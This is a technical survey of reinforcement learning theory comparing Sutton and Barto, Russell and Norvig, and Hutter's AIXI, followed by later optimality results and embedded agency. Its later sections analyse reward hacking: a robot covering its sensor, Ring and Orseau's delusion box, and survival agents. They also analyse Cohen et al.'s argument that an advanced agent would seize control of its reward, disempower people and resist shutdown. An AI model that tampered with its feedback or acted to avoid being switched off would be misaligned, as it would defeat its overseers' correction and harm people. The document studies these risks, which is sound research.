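Russell and Norvig begin with the *task environment*, which *Intelligent Agents* breaks down into performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors (PEAS for short). The measure is one point per clean square at each step. The environment is the floor and its rule about dirt. The actuators are the wheels, the suction motor and an arm that applies the sticker, and the sensors detect the robot's position and the dirt. Two entries in the agent function are

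[A, dirty, dirty] → suck

[A, dirty, dirty], [A, clean, dirty] → move right

Neither line contains a reward. The points exist only in the designer's description.

In Hutter's version, the environment is the function μ, which gives the probability of each percept after a given history and action. The agent acts before it perceives anything, so the starting condition of the floor has to be part of the environment's program. For the first cycle,

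μ((A, clean, dirty), 1 | suck) = 1

μ((A, clean, clean), 2 | cover) = 1

The program computes later percepts by going through the robot's actions in order and keeping a record of the dirt and the sticker.

Russell and Norvig's agent function depends only on percepts, while Hutter's policies may also depend on past actions. This could matter for a robot that perceives two clean squares and needs to know whether it has covered the lens. Hutter notes that the difference disappears for a deterministic policy, because the agent can reconstruct its past actions from its past percepts. A robot that sometimes acts at random has to remember its actions instead.

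### From states to histories and back

Every MDP is a special case of Hutter's form. Let the observation be the state itself. For any history h whose latest state is s, define

μ(s′, r | h, a) = p(s′, r | s, a)

This environment's response to an action depends only on the latest state in the history. The optimal values are also the same in both forms. Let δ be the largest difference, over all histories and actions, between the optimal value calculated from histories and the one calculated from states. Bellman's equation expresses each value as an expected next reward plus γ times an expected later value. The rewards and probabilities match, so only the later values can differ, and they differ by at most δ. Hence δ ≤ γδ, and since γ is less than 1, δ must be zero. For a fixed lifetime without discounting, working backwards from the last step gives the same result.

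The conversion also works in reverse if we treat each complete history as a state. But with 5 actions and 8 possible observations, the cleaning robot has 40 combinations per step and about 10¹⁶⁰ conceivable histories of 100 steps, compared with 16 states. Worse, no history ever recurs, so a Q-learning table would be useless. Hutter (2014) points out in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that Bellman's equations also change character. With 16 states they form a closed system that a computer can solve, but when histories are the states, the value of each one depends only on the values of longer histories.

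A useful conversion therefore needs a map φ that sends many histories to the same state. If the resulting states have the Markov property for both rewards and next states, the reduced process is an MDP. The argument about δ then applies again, so an optimal policy for the small MDP is optimal for the original problem. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives the example of chess against an opponent whose strategy never changes, where the current board is a sufficient summary of the history. In classical physics, the last two observations are roughly enough, because one observation gives positions but not velocities.

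The cleaning robot has to remember whether it has used the sticker, because a latest observation of two clean squares could mean a clean floor or a covered lens. With the lens open, there are 8 states. Once the lens is covered, the dirt has no effect on anything the robot receives, so the map can drop it, leaving 2 states, one for each position of the robot. The resulting MDP has 10 states instead of the 16 it would have if it still tracked the dirt after the lens was covered.

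The smaller MDP meets Hutter's standard for a translation. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) requires the map to leave the rewards unchanged, because maximising them is the agent's goal. The map doesn't have to preserve anything else the robot's owner might care about.

Hutter's 2014 paper shows that the reduced process need not even be an MDP. Histories can be grouped together if, for each action, their optimal values are nearly equal. Since values lie in a limited range, the number of groups needed has a limit that holds for every environment. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 2, values lie between 0 and 20. Sorting them into bins of width 1 for each of five actions gives at most 20⁵, or 3.2 million, groups. An accurate solution may need much narrower bins, but the number of groups remains finite.

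Hutter suggests that this result may explain why methods designed for MDPs sometimes work well outside them. It is less helpful to a designer, because sorting histories by their optimal values requires some knowledge of those values, which the agent was supposed to learn. Hutter sketches a learning algorithm but says it is not clear whether the theory will lead to better ones.

### What each framework assumes

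| | Sutton and Barto | Russell and Norvig | Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A state and a reward | A percept | An observation and a reward, added to its history |
| Where the goal is kept | In a reward computed outside the agent | In a performance measure applied to environment states | In the reward part of each percept |
| What is known beforehand | The possible states and actions, but usually not the dynamics | Whatever the designer builds in | Only a universal prior |
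| Environments allowed | Finite MDPs, in the basic theory | Any, including ones that change while the agent thinks | Any computable one that waits for the agent |
| Mistakes that cannot be undone | Possible, but they undermine the learning guarantees | Possible, and excusable if the choice was reasonable | Possible, and no agent can avoid them in every environment |
| What the theory describes | A learner | A standard for judging any program | An ideal that nobody can compute |

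Sutton and Barto's learner starts with more knowledge than the table suggests. A designer who lists the 16 states has already worked out that the condition of the lens matters and the time of day does not. AIXI gets no such list and has to discover the two squares from its percepts. But a designer can give it a floor plan as its first observation, and if the plan makes the environment easy to describe, AIXI should need little further evidence. Hutter concedes that there is no sharp line between programming such an agent and training it.

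The choice of states also determines how easily a designer can change the rules. Suppose dirt fell on every seventh step. Hutter's μ could depend on the number of steps in the history, while the MDP would need a counter in its state, which would multiply the number of states by seven. Neither formalism naturally describes dirt that keeps falling while the robot is deciding what to do, because in both, the environment changes only when the agent acts. Russell and Norvig include such cases, but they have no single equation that covers all their environments.

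Once the robot covers its lens with the sticker, it can't undo the mistake. Q-learning's convergence theorem requires it to keep trying actions in the states with an open lens, so the theorem can apply only if somebody keeps resetting the robot and removing the sticker. Sutton and Barto's *episodes*, such as separate games of chess, also start with a reset. In Hutter's notation, episodes are blocks of cycles whose percepts don't depend on earlier blocks.

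Hutter suggests a more lenient way to score an agent that can make irreversible mistakes in its single lifetime. Instead of measuring all the reward the agent loses, one can count the decisions on which it differs from an agent that knows the environment and faces the same history. In the HeavenHell example, choosing the road to hell then counts as one error, however long hell lasts. This is fairer to an agent that had no way of knowing which road to take, but it does little to help the owner of a robot that makes one irreversible error on its first day.

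### The covered sensor

Without the sticker, the three frameworks agree about this robot. Its best policy is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. It earns 1 on each of the first two steps, then alternates between 2 and 1 as new dirt falls and the robot cleans it up. The total is 149 in both reward and clean-square points. No policy does better, because both squares are never clean on two steps in a row.

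With the sticker, the two totals separate.

| Behaviour | Reward | Clean-square points |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with the lens open | 149 | 149 |
| Cover the lens on step 1, then wait | 200 | 0 |
| Cover the lens on step 1, then alternate between sucking and moving | 200 | 148 |

Russell and Norvig would judge the second robot a complete failure, since their measure depends on the actual state of the floor. A rational agent that knew what the sticker did would not use it, even if it meant to keep cleaning, because covering the lens wastes a step. This standard judges behaviour but does not guarantee that a robot somebody builds will meet it. The critic in their learning agent receives only percepts, so if it counts the squares that look clean, it will score the second robot at 200.

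Hutter's AIμ, the agent that knows the environment, prefers to cover the lens because doing so earns 200 rather than 149. It is indifferent between the second and third behaviours, but if sucking and moving reduced its reward even slightly, it would stand still. AIXI would first have to find out what the sticker does, so whether it tries the sticker depends on its prior and its remaining lifetime. Once it has tried it, it gets the maximum reward on every step.

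Hutter anticipated this behaviour. He wrote that AIXI might hack into its reward feedback but "will probably resist", as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking is unlikely to help its long-term survival. This argument works only if hacking reduces later rewards. Suppose the owner notices the dirty floor and switches off the robot, so that it earns nothing more. If this happens within 74 steps of covering the lens, a robot that covers it on step 1 earns at most 148, which is less than it would earn by cleaning honestly. But if the owner always takes ten steps to notice, AIμ does best by cleaning for 90 steps and covering the lens for the last ten, which earns 134 + 20 = 154, so the threat of being switched off delays the hacking without preventing it. Later researchers proved more general results about agents that can control their own observations.

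Sutton and Barto's agent has the same incentive. If the task never ends and γ = 0.9, covering the lens at the start is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, against about 14.3 for cleaning with the lens uncovered. No discount factor changes the order, because covering the lens earns 2 on every step and no policy can earn more than 2 on a step.

The boundary rule puts the computation of reward beyond the agent's arbitrary control, but it does not prevent the robot from covering the lens, because doing so leaves that computation alone and changes only what the lens can see. The 16-state MDP is an ordinary one with fixed dynamics, and covering the lens is an action that leads to high-reward states. The rule is a goal for the designer, who has to meet it by taking away the sticker, moving the sensor out of reach or changing the reward. A penalty of more than 51 for covering the lens would also be enough in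 the 100-step task, provided that something other than the covered sensor detects that the lens is covered.

Bowling and colleagues call a goal *subjective* if the agent could compute the reward from its own observations, and *objective* if an outside observer supplies it. Moving the sensor out of reach corresponds to changing the goal from subjective to objective. If the observer is a ceiling camera, the robot gets no reward for covering its own lens, but it could still tamper with the ceiling camera if it can reach it.

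### Whether this is one model

The three frameworks share a model of interaction. An MDP translates exactly into Hutter's form, and so does a Russell-Norvig environment if it is computable and waits for the agent to act. This supports the claim that one form can describe a very wide range of tasks.

The frameworks do not share a standard of success. Russell and Norvig's measure applies to the states of the environment, but Hutter's formal environment has no states, only the percepts that follow each history. A world where dirt remains behind the sticker and a world where the dirt vanishes when the robot applies the sticker produce the same percepts, so they are the same environment in Hutter's notation, and AIμ has no basis for ranking one above the other.

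Sutton and Barto's notation can represent either standard. With the 16 states, a designer can define the reward as the number of squares that are actually clean, so that covering the lens and waiting earns 0 while cleaning earns 149. The designer can't define this reward on the 10 states that suffice to predict the original rewards, because those states no longer record the dirt. Even with all 16 states, the equation only specifies the reward. A working robot also needs a device that can sense the floor and send that reward to the agent.

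## How well the universal agent performs: priors, optimality and approximations, 2010 to 2026

Nobody can run AIXI, and AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version, is far too slow to be useful. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) described the first approximation practical enough to run on an ordinary workstation. AIXI learns by weighting every program that could be its environment and plans by searching every possible future, and Veness and colleagues replaced both methods with ones that need less computation.

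### A version of AIXI that runs

Their agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each bit of the next percept from the most recent bits. One hypothesis might be that only the last bit matters, and another that the last three do. Each hypothesis is a small decision tree with prior weight 2^(−n), where n is the number of bits needed to write down the tree's shape. Larger trees therefore start with less weight, as longer programs do in AIXI.

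Averaging over these trees one at a time would take on the order of 2^(2ᴰ) operations for trees that look back D bits. *Context tree weighting*, an existing method for predicting bits, computes exactly the same average in about D operations, because the trees share branches. At each branching point it combines two possibilities with equal weight:

P = ½ P(stop here) + ½ P(branch for 0) × P(branch for 1)

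If D is 1, there are two trees, one that uses no past bits and one that uses the last bit, and each starts with weight ½. Both estimate the chance of a 1 as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) after a zeros and b ones, but the second tree keeps separate counts for each value of the last bit. If the agent sees eight bits that strictly alternate, the second tree gives them 70 times the probability that the first does. Its weight rises to 70/71, or about 99%, and the agent assigns probability 0.89 to the alternation continuing on the next bit.

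For planning, the agent samples futures. In one of the test games, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid has four moves and two possible rewards, so an exact plan 12 steps ahead would have 8¹², or about 69 billion, branches. The agent instead imagines 500 futures:

1. Starting from the present history, it chooses actions that have done well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.
2. The learned model supplies each percept by a random draw.
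3. On reaching a history it has not simulated before, the agent adds it to the search tree and finishes the future with random actions.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average for every history along the way.

It then takes the action with the best average. With unlimited simulations these averages would converge to the values of the exact plan.

The table shows the experience and search the agent needed to play each game at or near the optimum, and its average reward.

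| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per move | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
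| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

Nobody told the agent the rules of any game. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to keep playing scissors until rock beats it, and then play paper. This earns an average reward of 0.25 per round, which the agent achieved. In tic-tac-toe, however, the agent practised for half a million moves, which is a lot for that game, especially against an opponent that moves at random.

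Most of these games test learning more than planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the search tree with a simpler planner that compares only first moves, the average scores barely changed except in two games. The average fell to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors and from 3.97 to −0.97 in extended tiger, where the player must listen for a tiger while seated, then stand up before opening a door.

The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent could not see the whole maze. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought this design could not handle real images and audio.

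The approximation also leaves out AIXI's way of exploring, because a plan of 2 to 12 steps is usually too short to include the later rewards that new information makes possible. The agent therefore took random actions during training, at least 90% of the time at first. Its scores are evidence that AIXI's equation can guide the design of a working program, but they are little help in judging whether AIXI itself would explore enough.

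### When AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually do about as well as possible, averaged over time, in every computable environment. This standard compares the agent with the best policy from its present position onward, so an agent that has already fallen into the hell of HeavenHell still meets it, since nothing it could do would help. Even with this allowance, Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that the conjecture is false.

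An agent can stop exploring too soon. For example, it may have a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a second action that tests a hidden door, giving 0 until the door opens and 1 on every step after that. The agent gives probability ½ to the door never opening, ¼ to its opening at step 1, ⅛ to step 2, and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9, so finding the door open is worth an extra 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, while a failed test loses 0.5. Testing can be worthwhile only if the door has more than a 1-in-11 chance of ever opening. After a failed test at step 4, that chance is 1 in 17, so the agent never tests again. If the door opens at step 20, the agent will receive half the available reward forever.

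The agent has made no mistake according to its own probabilities. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) analyzes a similar case, in which an agent that explores at step 100 or later has no reason to explore again.

### A prior that punishes every deviation

AIXI's prior depends on which universal machine the designer chooses. A predictor with a badly chosen machine makes a limited number of extra mistakes, and then the data correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent has no such protection. Their construction works like this:

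1. Pick any policy π that a computer can follow, such as one that makes the can robot wait in the corridor forever.
2. Take an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ. Define a new environment ν that produces the same percepts as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Combine them into a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small number.

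The new mixture is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight through ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict exactly the same percepts, so no observation can favor one over the other. The agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) however long it lives. If the best possible value is 1, then

value of deviating ≤ [1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 < ε

AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it is 99% sure that any deviation leads to zero reward forever. It will stick with a policy that earns 2% of the maximum reward, even if the threat is imaginary and another action would give the maximum forever.

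Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. It can make AIXI fail at tasks as simple as predicting bits. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI will too, and so do worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about its next reward still predicts well, because the threat of losing later rewards doesn't affect it.

The machine behind such a prior is contrived, but it need not be very inefficient. For ε = 0.01, a program written for an ordinary machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the contrived one. One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine each be able to simulate the other with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine. The theorem shows that a universal prior can make AIXI timid, though not that a prior based on a natural machine would. In 2015 nobody had a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

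### What remains of the claim to be most intelligent

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose one policy did at least as well as another policy, π, in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history they share. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The supposedly better policy earns less reward than π in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. Pareto optimality, one of the properties Hutter had proved for AIXI, therefore rules out no policy, not even one that never does anything.

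AIXI also has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, but only if the agent and the test use the same universal machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary test. An ordinary AIXI can also score near the minimum if the test is designed against it. A tester who knows AIXI's first action can put 99.9% of the weight on an environment where that action leads to the minimum reward forever and every other action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The test's universal machine can also be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

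Legg and Hutter had expected the choice of machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents. This is now known to be false for machines in general, though it may still hold for the simple machines they had in mind. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that its remaining optimality results are all either trivial or dependent on the machine. Recent descriptions of AIXI are more careful than Hutter's original claim of universal optimality. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment and is optimal only on average under the universal prior, which is true by definition.

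### Agents that keep exploring

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Researchers then ask whether an agent is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that for every environment μ in a class, the gap

V*(h) − Vπ(h)

shrinks to zero as the history h grows. V* is the value of the best policy from that point on, and Vπ is the value of the agent's own policy. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter distinguished a strong version, in which the gap itself vanishes, from a weak one, in which only its average over time does. They proved that no computable agent can achieve either for all deterministic computable environments.

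Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved the claim in the title of their paper, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. In *Thompson sampling*, an old and simple method, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. It keeps each draw long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.9, covering 99% of it takes 44 steps.

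In the hidden-door example, about one draw in 17 after the failed test is an environment in which the door opens later, so the agent will eventually test again. The method also overcomes the dogmatic prior, because about one draw in a hundred is an environment without the threat. Its expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, but the gap itself does not shrink to zero with probability 1, because the agent never completely stops making exploratory mistakes.

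| Version | What must shrink to zero | An agent that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap, with probability 1 | Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner |
| In mean | The expected gap | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | The gap averaged over time, with probability 1 | BayesExp |

Lattimore's BayesExp sets aside periods for gathering as much information as possible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced the inquisitive agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. This agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Their proof covers all computable environments, including random ones, but applies only if the agent plans a limited distance ahead. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) had earlier obtained a guarantee in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* by making the agent optimistic about environments it has not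 ruled out. That guarantee covers finite and compact classes, which are much smaller than AIXI's.

Exploring this much loses reward. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. By its own probabilities, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 does best to keep pulling the first lever. Over 1,000 steps, it gets 10 less reward than if it had known which lever was best. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and so loses about 500.

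Exploration can do more harm in a dangerous environment, because an asymptotically optimal agent has to investigate every trap in case there is treasure inside. Once it is caught, every action is equally bad, so its behavior counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues advise taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt". They also prove that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best informed policy, shrinks to zero, but only in environments that let it recover from its mistakes. AIXI's reluctance to explore can be an advantage, since an agent that refuses to test whether a cliff is fatal survives, even though it is not asymptotically optimal.

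Hutter still treats AIXI as the gold standard. The 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues teaches readers to approximate it with context trees and sampled search. Its abstract says that AIXI "learns to act optimally in unknown environments", but according to the 2015 results, this holds only for suitable priors and environments. A standard that depends on a prior can still be useful, and Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may remain one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defends AIXI as the gold standard because it considers the most general class of environments, but acknowledges that a bad prior can keep it from ever acting optimally.

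### A universal agent without a model

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced the first agent proven optimal at this level of generality that does not learn a model of its environment. Like Q-learning, the agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike Q-learning, it predicts from the whole history and learns from returns it has received, without using one estimate to correct another.

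Because a return counts rewards over the next H steps, the agent has to wait H steps to find out whether a prediction was right. AIQI therefore inserts past returns into its history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H, and keeps N separate predictors, which it uses in turn. Each predictor is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, like AIXI's, but the hypotheses are about returns instead of environments. The agent acts at random on a small fraction of steps.

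Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin ε, suitable settings ensure that AIQI eventually stays within ε of optimal, with probability 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, their formulas allow random actions on one step in 1,000, returns rounded to 1,000 levels and 104 predictors. AIQI's value also comes within ε of AIXI's when both are evaluated on AIXI's mixture of environments. Like the other asymptotic results, this one doesn't establish how long learning takes or protect the agent from traps.

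The proof assumes that one of AIQI's hypotheses correctly describes the returns AIQI will get, a condition that AIXI doesn't need. This is circular, because the returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee handle the circularity with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. The difficulty is related to the problems of agents that are part of their own environment.

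AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching someone else. Suppose a lock gives a reward of 1 for entering the correct two-digit code and 0.2 for starting with any wrong digit. AIQI watches an operator who gets the second digit right only 10% of the time after entering the correct first digit. It learns that the correct first digit is followed by an average reward of 0.1, so it prefers a wrong one. An agent that plans with a mixture of environments, like the one in Hutter's 2002 theorem on self-optimising policies, could learn how the lock works and enter the whole code.

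Kim and Lee also built a working version of AIQI with context trees and compared it with the Monte Carlo approximation on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it doesn't simulate futures. To keep the running time manageable, they gave the Monte Carlo agent only 40 simulations per move on the grid and stopped it after 10,000 cycles, although it had originally needed 5 million for poker. They acknowledge that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiment is therefore evidence that AIQI needs less computation, but not that it eventually plays better.

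## Agents that are part of their environment, 2011 to 2025

Hutter's AIXI, Sutton and Barto's learner and Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program are all modeled as separate from the world they act on. A real robot's program, by contrast, runs on a chip that can overheat and in memory that somebody can erase, and the robot's gripper may be able to reach the wire that carries its reward.

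Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference with two characters. Alexei acts on his world from outside, like someone playing a video game. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, meaning she is part of the world she acts in. AIXI is a good theoretical model of Alexei, but Emmy's situation is much more confusing. She may be able to alter her reward signal, and the world can alter or destroy her. She also has to predict a world that contains herself, and perhaps other agents as complex as she is.

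### The delusion box

The cleaning robot in the earlier example covered its dirt sensor with a sticker. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave their agents a more flexible device, the *delusion box*. Every percept passes through this box before it reaches the agent. The box initially leaves percepts unchanged, but with each action the agent also sends it a program that can replace them with any others.

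Ring and Orseau compared four agents modelled on AIXI that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its percepts | Gives itself the maximum reward on every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, as judged from its observations | Produces observations that count as reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
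| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box by the time

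P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. If r is 0.9, it is about 0.91.

The goal-seeking agent needs far less evidence, because the value it places on the goal halves with each step of delay. If it needs 20 steps to reach the goal but only 3 to fake the observations, successful faking is worth 2¹⁷ (131,072) times as much. The agent will therefore try faking whenever it puts the chance that the box exists above 1 in 131,072.

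Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the delusion box, because it wrote the box's program itself and the output teaches it nothing about the outside world. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect one that has to learn its environment to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But such an agent has no reason to do a task like collecting cans, or to avoid taking things apart when it could learn from doing so.

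The goal-seeking agent deludes itself even though it receives no reward. The problem therefore comes from judging success by the agent's inputs, and reward is only one such input. Bill Hibbard proposed defining success on the agent's model of the world instead, so that a cleaning robot would count the clean squares in its model rather than those its sensor shows. This requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have worse and simpler accidents anyway, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. However, a model can predict every percept accurately and still be the wrong one for defining success. For example, the cleaning robot's ten-state model leaves out the dirt once the lens is covered.

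### Would an agent look for such a box?

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents had explored enough to learn about the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find something like the box. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

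In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which reward is the number on the box, or a *proximal* model, in which reward is the number the camera reads. Both fit the data equally well until the agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera reads and prevent anybody from interfering.

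The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
3. It does not start out heavily biased towards the distal model.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it control of its reward.
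6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker ones, including people, at a game that it is possible to win.

A calculation shows how the second, third and fourth work together. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.1, earns 0.7 per step by ordinary work, and could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera's view. If the agent gives up one point of reward to run the experiment, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for each later step, so the experiment is worthwhile if more than about 33 steps remain. If the probability is one in a billion, more than 3 billion steps must remain.

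Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to some agents. A chess program has little reason to consider the hypothesis that it is on a planet with people who could be made to change its score, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may never gain enough from an experiment to justify running it. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, which is one reason he thinks it could be safe.

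An obvious precaution is to cover the camera during training and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the proximal model needs only a small amendment, so that reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He leaves open whether many such amendments could make the model too complicated for the agent to give it much weight.

People would switch off an agent that merely held up a piece of paper, so Cohen expects a competent agent to gain power over them first. It would then spend all the energy it could get on protecting its reward, including energy that people need for growing food. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already reviewed arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power for this reason. Hutter had earlier written that AIXI would probably resist hacking its reward, the opposite of the view in the 2021 paper.

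The best-known reply is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task, such as getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any, to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent does not qualify just because it collects a lot of reward. The interviewers compare training to breeding dogs. If a breeder keeps the best dog in each litter, the dogs get better at the task without having to know or care about the selection. Turner later specified that the essay concerns *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward, without learning a model of the world.

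Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must learn during each game what counts as success, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

These positions are largely compatible. Cohen's argument is about an agent that already plans for reward and learns where that reward comes from, while Turner's is about whether training produces such an agent. Cohen's argument is strong for AIXI, which plans for reward by definition, although the third assumption still depends on the prior. Applying the argument to a trained system requires showing that the first two assumptions hold.

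### When the world can change the agent

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step. Suppose a robot with ten steps left earns a reward of 1 for each search. It can instead press a button that gives a reward of 2 but replaces its program with one that always waits, which earns nothing. An agent that plans like AIXI and knows how the world responds to each action values pressing the button at 2 + 9 = 11, because it expects to make nine more searches afterward. It values searching for all ten steps at 10, so it presses the button and gets a total of 2.

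In the second half of their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They also introduced a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code. Under simplifying conditions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent, because the box can supply the maximum reward forever and the agent only needs to protect the program that operates it. Their proof allows just one alternative program, a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0, and assumes that the agent can still see the outside world while it deludes itself. The prediction-seeking agent is worse off because it has to replace its observations with predictable ones, which prevents it from seeing approaching danger.

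Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) places the agent inside its environment in two stages. In the first, a *space-embedded* agent has its code and memory stored in the environment, but a separate, infinitely fast computer runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program runs next. Space embedding alone rules out a universally best agent, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

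A *space-time-embedded* agent has no separate computer. The environment runs the agent's program, so the agent has only the time and memory that the world provides. Write π₁ for the agent's initial program, of at most l bits, and πₜ for whatever the environment has turned it into by step t. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest V(π₁), where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

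Here ρ gives the probability of each next state of the program, u scores the sequence so far, and γₜ weights step t. AIXI's equation has a maximum at every step because the agent makes a choice there, but this equation has one only at the first step, where the programmers choose π₁. After that, the physics of the world produces each new state of the program.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square block of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and its score is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting block whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may need to detect and avoid gliders. The boundary between agent and environment can soon blur or disappear, and the heart may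 drift away from the cells where it began.

Like bounded optimality, this definition selects a program instead of an action. It also avoids the puzzle of an agent that has to reason about its own reasoning, because each candidate program gets the score it would earn, however well it handles that puzzle. But calculating the scores requires knowing ρ, a description of the universe, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we "greatly lack insight" into it. Wyeth and Hutter later objected that the most extreme version of this model assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

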